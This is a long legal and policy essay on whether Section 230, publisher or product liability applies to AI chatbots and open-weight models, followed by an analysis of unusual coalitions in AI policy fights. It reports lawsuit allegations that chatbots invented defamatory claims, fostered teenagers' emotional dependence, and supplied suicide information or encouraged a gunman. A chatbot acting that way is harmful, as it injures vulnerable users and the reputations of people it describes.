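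### The test in Section 230

Section 230 protects a company only for information "provided by another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company can lose protection for something it only helped to write. A literal reading would leave very little protection, since every website helps its users to post, so courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

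In 2008 the Ninth Circuit applied this test to Roommates.com, a website for people who wanted to share a home. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used their answers to filter listings. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content, so it lost its immunity for that content. It kept its immunity for what users wrote in an open comment box.

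*Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Judge Richard Seeborg applied the same test to generative AI in two cases on 24 March 2026. Both concerned Facebook ads in which scammers promoted Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck*, investors alleged that Meta's advertising tool had written some of the false text, and Seeborg denied Meta immunity. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread ads the scammers wrote, and Seeborg ruled for Meta.

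In June he dismissed *Bouck* as well, reasoning that if Meta's own statements had persuaded people to buy shares, the complaint was really about securities fraud, and federal law displaced the investors' state claims. Roommates.com also lost its immunity but won in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit decided that housing law doesn't cover choosing a flatmate. So a company without immunity may still win, but it has to pay lawyers for longer.

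Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, think it probably doesn't cover generative AI. Cox told The Washington Post in 2023 that the law "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*. Above the Law's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* reports that Wyden agrees. That September, Wyden and Cox (2023) called AI "uncharted territory" in *The authors of Section 230*. Brad Carson, who regrets much of what Section 230 became, told the Senate Commerce Committee that courts should not stretch it to cover AI output.

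Their opinions don't bind judges, who must interpret the text Congress passed. Louis Shaheen, a lawyer whose article appears in The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*, thinks the text does protect chatbot companies, since they run interactive services and the output comes from what users type. He considers this result harmful and would limit immunity to companies that take steps to prevent harm.

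### Three comparisons, four cases

A host is liable for almost nothing its users post. A publisher is liable for what it prints, though American free speech law usually requires proof that it was at fault. A manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defective design, sometimes without proof of carelessness. Which category an AI company falls into determines who pays for harm, which is why the law professors Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones want lawmakers to settle what they value before they classify the technology.

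| Case | If the company is a host | If it is a publisher | If it is a manufacturer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot invents a defamatory claim | Probably nobody, unless the user asked for it or spread it | The company, if it was at fault | Probably nobody, since product law seldom covers reputation |
| A chatbot repeats a defamatory web page | The page's author | The author, and the company if it was at fault | Probably nobody |
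| A chatbot harms a teenager | Probably nobody | The company, but only if free speech law allows it | The company, if a design defect caused the harm |
| A stranger alters downloaded weights, and the result causes harm | The stranger | Whoever runs the altered model | Whoever altered or deployed it, and perhaps the original developer |

### An invented accusation

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to an embezzlement scheme. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would take the answer as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce such errors showed it hadn't been negligent.

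OpenAI did not invoke Section 230. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (Tran, 2026) suggests a reason. AI companies want the First Amendment to cover a chatbot's output as speech, and they also want Section 230 to cover them as services. A judge asked to rule on both claims might decide that the output isn't speech at all, and the companies would lose both protections. OpenAI could win without asking for such a ruling.

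Tran also writes that no company had materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text, although Meta had already raised it in *Bouck* by April. In *AR117*, a proposed California Assembly resolution, lawmakers complain that large technology companies have begun claiming Section 230 immunity for their own chatbots.

Google also avoided the question when the activist Robby Starbuck sued it in Delaware. He complained of 22 answers from its AI tools, including an invented criminal record. Google didn't argue that any of them were true. It argued that he hadn't identified who read them, what losses they caused him, or who at Google knew they were false. Adams (2026), the judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, let the case go ahead on 24 July 2026.

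Adams pointed out that OpenAI won against Walters only after both sides gathered evidence. Starbuck also says he warned Google's legal department twice before any of the 22 answers appeared, whereas Walters couldn't show that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the error. But at this stage, Delaware judges ask only whether a claim is possible. Adams even accepted for now the allegation that Google's AI admitted telling 2,843,917 users falsehoods about Starbuck, although a tool that generates false convictions may also generate false statistics. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that Starbuck will win.

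If a company did claim immunity for an accusation its chatbot invented, it would probably argue that the chatbot only remixes its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail when the false claim did not exist before the chatbot produced it. The law professor Eugene Volokh adds that immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue, since the user only asked a question.

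The answer is less clear when the user asks for the falsehood. R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* gives the example of a user asking ChatGPT for a harmful falsehood about the actor Tony Danza. ChatGPT refused, but if it had complied, the user would share the blame. Jess Miers, the law professor whose idea for a liability shield Techdirt adopted, says it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards.

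### A repeated web page

The host comparison works best when a chatbot quotes a page word for word. In *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), Chinmayi Sharma says courts are comfortable treating quotes and snippets as other people's content. Goldman likewise says in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* that Section 230 can cover verbatim republication. Someone defamed by the quoted text could still sue the page's author.

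But chatbots usually paraphrase. Suppose a local paper reports that police questioned a teacher and cleared her, and a chatbot's summary leaves out that they cleared her. The summary creates a false impression using only facts from the paper. The company probably loses its immunity under the material-contribution test, because the omission makes the summary defamatory. A link to the source doesn't settle the matter either, because the source itself may be invented, as Starbuck alleges happened with Google's tools.

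### A teenager harmed

In February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which developed Character.AI, and Google, which had ties to the company. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on her case, told Nolan that Character Technologies never claimed Section 230 and relied on other defences, including the First Amendment.

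In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed. She said the company had failed to explain why words "strung together by an LLM are speech". She treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, such as missing age checks, but not where it concerned the ideas in the conversations. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) notes that she also allowed claims against Google as a supplier of the underlying technology. Conway decided only that Garcia could try to prove a design defect, so Tran overstates the ruling in writing that the court resolved the question as one. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury will hear the case and no appeals court will review the ruling.

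Conway's distinction has an older parallel. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher wasn't liable. The judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them more like a compass than a book. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it discusses philosophy and the chart when it guides someone step by step, and it can do both in one conversation.

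The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT made their son emotionally dependent on it, gave him information about methods of suicide and lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI denies responsibility. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated their suit with eleven others in February 2026 as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the users' ages in five of the deaths, and only two were minors.

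In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases. One is over the death of Mathias Habib, who was 15 and, according to his family, had no history of mental illness. In the other two, adults say that months of using ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. The group expects all three to join the coordinated proceeding. Its lawyers will have to prove that ChatGPT's design caused these harms, which may be harder than overcoming a Section 230 defense.

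Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week, and Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider similar claims. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI told parents and the public that its products were safe when they weren't. This charge avoids much of the argument over whether an AI company is a host or a maker. OpenAI's statements about safety are its own, so Section 230 can't cover them, and a judge doesn't have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

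Another suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That defence is more natural here than in Raine's case, since the user chose to harm others.

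Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that features which generate new output could lose both Section 230 and free speech protection, even though the reason for losing the first, that the words are the company's own, would seem to support the second. Conway's ruling shows how a company could lose both, although she left the speech question open for later in the case.

### Weights that a stranger altered

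Suppose someone downloads an open model, removes its safeguards and posts the altered model publicly. A startup then uses it to build a companion app that harms a teenager. The startup is the most likely defendant. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, says liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology. The deployer may have a claim against the company that trained the model, depending on how much the deployer changed it.

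The website that held the file is a host in the ordinary sense, since somebody else provided the weights, and Section 230 would probably protect it. The original developer can't rely on that law as easily, because it doesn't run the app, see the conversations or store the altered file.

American product law has dealt with removed safeguards before. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a young worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for a design the factory had altered, despite evidence that the manufacturer knew about the practice. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder with its guard removed, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about alterations it can foresee. Some other states go further and hold a manufacturer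 liable if it should have foreseen the change.

Developers of open models can foresee that people will remove the safeguards, since people have already done so with thousands of models. Under the stricter rule, a developer might have to show that its model was acceptably safe even with its safeguards removed. Under New York's rule, a warning might be enough, though the teenager using the app would probably never see it. The *Cox* ruling doesn't apply here because it covers only copyright.

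### Bills and state laws

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have removed Section 230's protection from any claim involving a service's "use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". Ted Cruz objected and blocked it in the Senate. The wording was broad enough to cover a website that only hosts other people's models, and perhaps one that uses AI to tidy up users' posts.

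In September 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people and attorneys general could sue a developer for a defective design or an inadequate warning, and the developer couldn't use its terms of service to avoid liability. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as a developer, which would help the original developer in the case of the altered weights.

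The White House took the opposite position in its March 2026 legislative framework, which asked Congress to stop states from holding developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". States could still enforce their child protection and consumer laws. Tran thinks this would serve some of the same functions as Section 230, and expects disputes about where a design failure ends and a user's conduct begins. The rule would probably help OpenAI in the Florida State case, because the gunman broke the law, but help it much less in the Raine case, because Adam Raine did not break the law.

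California's SB 243, the source of the suicide protocols that Techdirt objects to, has been in force since January 2026. It also requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI to people who might think they are human, and to keep sexually explicit material from minors. Tran expects specific duties like these to survive a federal ban on liability for third parties' conduct, but thinks a duty to keep adapting safeguards to users' behaviour would be easier to challenge. Another California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI acted on its own.

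### The best arguments on each side

The strongest argument for immunity is the cost of being sued, which helped ruin Veoh even though it won. Millions of people type whatever they like into chatbots, and even a careful developer's chatbot will sometimes produce something harmful. Section 230 helps defendants mostly by ending cases early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit weakened that benefit by ruling that Meta couldn't immediately appeal a refusal of immunity. Cope (2026), writing for EFF in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that this makes it harder for both large and small services to get out of lawsuits early.

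In 2023 Miers argued that Section 230 already covered generative AI. She now thinks developers at least partly create what their chatbots write, and she wants a new immunity designed for the technology. But if that immunity depends on whether a company's safeguards were reasonable, a judge would need evidence to decide, and so couldn't dismiss the case early. A statute could avoid this by listing steps that are easy to check, as the copyright safe harbours of 1998 did, but then companies would have little reason to do more than the list required.

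The case for product liability rests on the company's control over how a model is trained, how much it flatters people, whether it remembers past conversations and whether children may use it. The company also holds the test results, which parents can obtain only by suing. Liability also gives the company a reason to act before a regulator does. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, though politicians and regulators were also pressing it.

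Product liability is harder to apply to a chatbot because its design shows up mostly as words. A judge can require an age check without ruling on what anyone may say, but a rule that a chatbot must be less agreeable to a despairing user is partly a rule about speech. Techdirt's fear that companies will end such conversations is also reasonable. On balance, product liability seems to fit age checks, warnings and crisis protocols well but an isolated bad answer poorly. Nearly all the companies sued so far have avoided testing whether Section 230 covers their chatbots' words, which suggests they expect little protection from it.

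### Where the platform and open-source comparisons collide

People who defend platforms argue that a host shouldn't be held responsible for what its users do, partly because the host can take harmful material down. People who defend open source argue that a programmer who gives code away shouldn't be held responsible for what strangers do with it, and most open-source licences disclaim liability. Open-weight developers would like both protections, but they can't take anything down, and many are companies that also sell their released models as a service.

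If liability depends on control, the developer of a closed model will face more lawsuits than the developer of an equally dangerous open one, because it can watch conversations and correct the model. A company could then reduce its legal risk by publishing the weights and giving up that control. If liability attaches to releasing a dangerous model, that incentive disappears, but a university or small laboratory would take on a risk that only large companies can insure against. The White House rule favours open developers most, because most of the harm their models do happens through somebody else's actions.

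Liability could instead depend on what the developer knew on the day of release. A company that had tested its model without safeguards and found it harmless could release it with little legal risk, while one that hadn't tested could be held liable. This rule resembles the pre-release tests that Amodei wants, except that a court would apply it after someone was hurt.

### The European Union

The EU has no Section 230, but it has had an EU-wide law on defective products since 1985. Its 2024 replacement explicitly covers software and AI systems. The new law applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to a chatbot.

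An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not damage to reputation, so Starbuck would gain nothing. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence. They may also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise after sale while it still controls the product, for example through updates.

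European law also distinguishes bad information from a defective product. An Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when the author meant minutes, and a reader was hurt. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The introductory text of the EU's new product liability directive confirms that information is not a product. A family suing over a chatbot will therefore have to argue, as Garcia did, that the software was defective, not just that its words were wrong.

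The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Volunteers are therefore not liable for their code, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for that product's defects. Moonshot would struggle to use the exemption for Kimi K3, because it sells access to the same model and the model's licence restricts large hosting businesses. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. The stranger who posted altered weights for free would probably not be liable, but the startup that built an app on them would be. Whether Moonshot or another original developer would also be liable depends on whether a court thinks that a model with such easily removed safeguards was already defective before anyone altered it.

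## Unexpected alliances, and whether ideas or interests explain them

Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican who rarely agrees with Democrats, wrote one AI liability bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal and another with Democrat Dick Durbin. AI policy has produced many such alliances. Microsoft, whose then chief executive once called Linux a cancer, signed the July letter alongside the Linux Foundation, which employs Linux's creator. EFF has fought the government over surveillance for decades, and it now agrees with the Justice Department about copyright. Scholars mostly explain alliances by either shared beliefs or material interests, and the two explanations lead to different predictions.

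### What each explanation predicts

Political scientist Paul Sabatier published the best-known account of belief-driven alliances in 1988 and later developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. Their advocacy coalition framework sorts beliefs into three layers. The deepest layer consists of general values, such as how much liberty matters compared with equality. The middle layer consists of "policy core" beliefs about one area of policy, including how serious its problems are, what causes them, and whether markets or governments should deal with them. The top layer consists of opinions about details, such as which agency should enforce a rule. People almost never change their values, seldom change their policy core beliefs, and give up the details fairly easily. Those who share policy core beliefs tend to work together, so Sabatier expected the sides in a dispute to stay much the same for a decade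 or more.

The interest account draws heavily on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained how this produces odd allies. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers liked the laws because they could sell illegal liquor all day without competition. The two groups didn't need to meet or agree about anything else.

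A group that acts on belief should keep its position after it stops benefiting, even when the position helps people it dislikes. A group that acts on interest should change its position when its business changes, and then find new arguments. Belief and interest usually favor the same position, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell them apart, so the informative cases are those where they conflict. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also expected groups that exist for a cause to have less freedom to change position than groups that exist to make their members money, because supporters of a cause leave when its leaders abandon it. A company changing its position is therefore weak evidence against their framework.

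| Dispute | In favour | Against | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models (2024) | The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and other sponsors, AI scientists, actors' unions, Elon Musk and, cautiously, Anthropic | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats | The legislature passed it in August; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September |
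| A moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Senator Ted Cruz and trade groups for large technology companies | State attorneys general, Republican governors, child-safety groups, Steve Bannon and Anthropic | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July |
| Leaving open weights unrestricted (July 2026) | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, joined later by Google and OpenAI | Officials who were considering a ban on Chinese models | Officials were still considering restrictions in September |
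| Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon (2026) | EFF, the ACLU, the Cato Institute and technology trade groups | The Pentagon | A judge ruled for Anthropic in August; an appeals court upheld a separate designation in September |
| Treating AI training as fair use, in the case against OpenAI (2026) | OpenAI, Microsoft, the Justice Department, EFF and library associations | The New York Times, the Authors Guild, record labels and, in Congress, Hawley and Marsha Blackburn | Pending |

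### California's safety bill

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut down the copies they controlled, and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to comply led to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

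The bill divided people who usually vote the same way. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists leading voices on each side and says the split "does not follow traditional dividing lines". The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Elon Musk supported the bill. Pelosi, Representative Ro Khanna, San Francisco Mayor London Breed, Meta and Google opposed it. The list mistakenly puts OpenAI among the supporters, but OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 to oppose the bill.

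OpenAI's record fits the interest account fairly well. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that the United States should consider licensing the most capable models. The company later opposed a state bill that was much milder than licensing, arguing that safety rules should come from the federal government. That could be a sincere belief about who should make the rules. But in March 2025, with no federal law close to passing, OpenAI no longer called for compulsory federal rules and instead proposed a voluntary federal partnership that would exempt companies from state laws.

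Anthropic's position is harder to classify. It asked Wiener for amendments in July 2024 and got many of them, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This support went partly against Anthropic's interests, because the law would have bound the company. But Anthropic had already published a safety plan, and the law would have demanded more of rivals that hadn't, such as Meta at the time. Anthropic has continued to back state AI laws since then, according to Axios, which is consistent with conviction, although two years is a short time by Sabatier's standard.

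Supporters of open models also worried that the original developer would be held responsible for what other people did with its weights. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies in the developer's control and shifted responsibility to anyone who spent $10 million or more on further training. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the non-profit EleutherAI still raised concerns in joint comments. Meta, which had an obvious stake, made a similar argument. Mozilla had no plans to spend $100 million training a model, so its objection is better evidence of belief than Meta's.

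Some employees also disagreed with their companies. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, urged Newsom to sign the bill, which their companies opposed. In his veto message, Newsom objected that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His reasoning would have justified a broader law, which most of the companies lobbying him wanted even less.

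### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause to tie broadband funding to compliance, which helped it meet the rules for budget bills. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, campaigned against the clause from the right, and Amodei called it too blunt.

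Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, decided the outcome. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians' voices from AI imitation, and the moratorium threatened it. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for child safety and for people's voices and likenesses. She abandoned the deal the next day, saying its wording still left children, creators and conservatives exposed. Early on 1 July the Senate adopted her amendment to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against the amendment.

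The senators were less united than the 99 votes suggest. Cruz voted to remove his own clause once he knew he had lost, and a senator has little reason to go on record defending an unpopular measure that is about to fail. The vote shows that the moratorium had become politically toxic, but not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

The winning side's reasons were also very different, but its members only had to stop the proposal, so they didn't need to agree on what should replace it. Governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers, a non-financial interest. Child-safety groups feared another Section 230. Blackburn was motivated both by belief and by the interests of Nashville's musicians, who are her constituents.

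In December 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn announced a federal framework called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a release from her office, carried endorsements from Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who had also fought the moratorium. Davis praised the bill for protecting "children, conservatives, communities, and creators". In a later statement from her office, *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, he also praised it for ending "the 50-state patchwork", as Cruz had wanted to do.

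In Sabatier's terms, Davis's policy core belief seems to be that large technology companies harm the groups he names, and state power was a detail he could give up. But party loyalty is a simpler explanation, and it may account for his change at least as well. By then Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws, and Davis credits that order with setting national policy. Neither Sabatier's framework nor a simple account of material interest gives party loyalty much of a role.

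### The open-weights letter

The July 2026 letter is a rare case where a prediction based on companies' interests could be checked within days. When 25 companies and groups published it on 24 July, Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that the three biggest absentees were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell access to closed models, so they had the most to gain from a crackdown on open ones. By the following Monday, Google and OpenAI had signed.

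Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests a different interest. Weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI had worked "very closely with the government" before releasing its own. OpenAI may have feared officials deciding which models a company can sell more than it feared cheap competitors. This is plausible, but interests could also have explained a refusal to sign, given OpenAI's business of selling closed models.

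Forlini is more convincing about the other signatories. Nvidia may need new customers for its chips if OpenAI and Anthropic start making their own. Replit builds coding tools on other companies' models, so it benefits from cheaper and more adaptable ones. Its president, Michele Catasta, told her openly that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Forlini also thinks some of the signatories' stated concern is genuine.

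Microsoft's position on open source followed its commercial interests. In 2001 it sold software licences, and its executives attacked a licence that required people to share code. It later moved much of its business to renting out computers, and many of its customers wanted to run Linux on them. It joined the Linux Foundation in 2016. Large technology companies help fund the foundation, so Microsoft's membership is unsurprising.

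Mozilla has argued for open technology since it began, regardless of who benefited. But the organisations that grew out of the free software movement are mostly missing from the list of signatures that Microsoft published. The list includes EleutherAI and WordPress.org, but not the Free Software Foundation, the Open Source Initiative or the Software Freedom Conservancy. It also includes many companies that mainly use software, such as Uber, DoorDash and Spotify. Absence doesn't prove opposition, since some groups may not have been invited, and the Open Source Initiative backed calls for more open American models two months later. Still, most of the organisations citing the 1980s pioneers are businesses that make, host or use AI models.

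Anthropic is the hardest case to explain by interest alone. Axios described it as alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google "still depend on". The three companies have similar businesses but did not all make the same choice, so something besides the business must account for the difference. One possible explanation is Amodei's belief that open models may help attackers more than defenders. Another is that Anthropic had accused Chinese developers of distilling its models, and the signatories had made a point of defending distillation.

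Four days after the letter, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools to slow AI development deliberately if necessary. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on the letter, but a leader from each signed the petition. Someone can consistently want both open weights and slower frontier development, but Pachocki's view could not have been inferred from OpenAI's signature on the letter.

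### EFF and Anthropic against the Pentagon

EFF's defence of Anthropic is better evidence that beliefs can explain alliances, because EFF rejects much of what Anthropic says about its own products. EFF argued that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk to punish it for its speech. In its statement defending the company, EFF also complained that Anthropic had "contributed to public anxieties" by calling Mythos too dangerous to release, and it told regulators to cut through the hype.

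Few of the groups that joined EFF agree with it on much else. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) brought together a free-speech group, EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute, a First Amendment lawyers' association and the Chamber of Progress, a lobby group funded by technology companies. Outsiders file such "friend of the court" briefs to advise a judge. In the related appeal, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, filed with the Center for Democracy and Technology in support of Anthropic. A teachers' union and a group of religious investors also took Anthropic's side. When Anthropic filed its own brief in that appeal, nobody outside the government had filed in support of the Pentagon.

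These groups agreed, for different reasons, on one narrow proposition, that the government may not punish a company for criticising it. TechNet and three other trade groups wrote about the damage to the technology sector and to the government's normal contracting procedures. Their members sell to the government and could be punished next, so they resemble Yandle's bootleggers, though their interest is respectable. *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026) came from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group that seldom has much to do with teachers' unions.

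EFF appears to act on principle rather than in Anthropic's interest, though it also helps the company in copyright cases. In April 2026, its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) defended Anthropic's training against music publishers. But EFF made the same free-speech argument for Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, in the 1990s, and it opposes the preemption of state AI laws that much of the industry wants.

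The August ruling gave the coalition little beyond what its members agreed on. The judge found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" but, as EFF (2026) acknowledges, did not decide whether a company's rules about how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech. EFF added that Anthropic was not "morally unimpeachable" and that Congress should pass privacy laws so that people don't have to rely on a company's scruples. Anthropic's other allies might not all support such laws, especially the trade groups whose members make money by collecting data.

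### Fair use

The longest-lasting alliance is over copyright. EFF defended a file-sharing company in 2005, and it has repeatedly filed briefs supporting the defendants in AI training cases. It joined library groups, the Internet Archive and the consumer group Public Knowledge in supporting Ross, the startup that Thomson Reuters sued (Library Copyright Alliance, *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief* (2025)). In an authors' lawsuit over language models from the software company Databricks, EFF filed with Chamber of Progress, the lobby group that had joined it in the Pentagon case (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026)). EFF has kept the same position, which once helped small companies and now helps some of the largest in the world.

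Others have also been on this side for decades. In *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, Hendrix (2026) reviewed the 56 outside briefs that Judge Sidney Stein accepted in November. The American Library Association shared one with the Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics makers. Libraries and electronics makers had already campaigned together in the 1990s over what became the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Rick Boucher, a former Democratic congressman who joined another brief for OpenAI, had sponsored bills two decades earlier to protect fair use from the ban on breaking digital locks. Sabatier predicted this sort of stability, although the electronics makers' interests have hardly changed either.

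Groups that share a belief can still take opposite sides. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, filed in support of the Times and the authors, while Public Knowledge and EFF filed in support of OpenAI. All three fear concentrated power, but they disagree on the factual question of whether paying for training data would weaken the dominant AI companies or protect them from newcomers.

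The US Department of Justice took the same side as EFF, but for reasons EFF has never given. Its lawyers began with American "global AI dominance" and national security. The administration's view had also shifted. In March 2026 the White House said that training doesn't violate copyright but that the courts should settle the question. In September the administration's lawyers asked a court to settle it in OpenAI's favour.

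Some Democrats suspect that companies influenced the filing. Fischer (2026) reports in *Scoop* that seven House Democrats signed a draft letter asking which outside companies had supplied analysis or briefing material for it. The department hadn't consulted the Copyright Office or the patent office, and no career antitrust lawyer had signed the filing. Some circumstantial evidence supports the Democrats' suspicion. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) reports that the Chamber of Progress urged the administration, ten months before the filing, to intervene in AI copyright cases in support of fair use. But Trump had said in July 2025, before that request, that AI developers couldn't be expected to pay for everything their models read, so the lobbyists may have been urging a position he already held.

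Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, is one of the signatories. He opposed SB 1047, as the largest AI companies did, and now questions the government's help for OpenAI. No Republican had signed by 17 November, although two prominent Republican senators agree with the authors about copyright.

One of those senators is Hawley. At his July 2025 hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2025), he attacked AI developers' use of copyrighted books. He called it "the largest intellectual property theft in American history", according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. The following week, he and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue developers for training on their work or personal data without consent. Hawley's state, Missouri, has little entertainment industry, and he has taken a similar position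 against technology companies on Section 230 and product liability. He probably sincerely believes that these companies have too much power, and copyright is another way to hold them accountable.

Blackburn's case is less clear because her belief and Nashville's interest coincide. Her draft would declare that training on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office). She has also written a bill with Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that would let copyright owners use the courts to find out whether a developer trained on their work, as The Spokesman-Review reported. The Authors Guild welcomed her draft, which put the Guild on the same side as Bannon and Davis. Conservatives who want fewer rules for AI were furious. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects to the fair use provision in particular.

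Critics of copyright know that AI companies, their newest allies, have their own reasons for wanting to limit it. In Techdirt's *AI Is Making Many People Rethink Copyright*, Glyn Moody argues that attempts to limit copyright always failed because no group had enough political power to oppose the entertainment industry, and he thinks AI companies now do. One of his readers expected them to win an exception for training and leave the rest of copyright as harsh as before. If interests explain the alliance, this worry follows directly, and OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek gives it some support.

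### What a signature leaves out

Both sides of the OpenAI case claim broad support. The Copyright Alliance's Harfield (2026) reported that most of the first 52 outside briefs backed the copyright owners. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists the kinds of people who backed fair use, including authors, journalists, librarians and economists. Both accounts can be accurate, because one brief can represent several people or organisations. For example, the 14 organisations Hendrix names on the side of OpenAI and Microsoft filed nine briefs between them.

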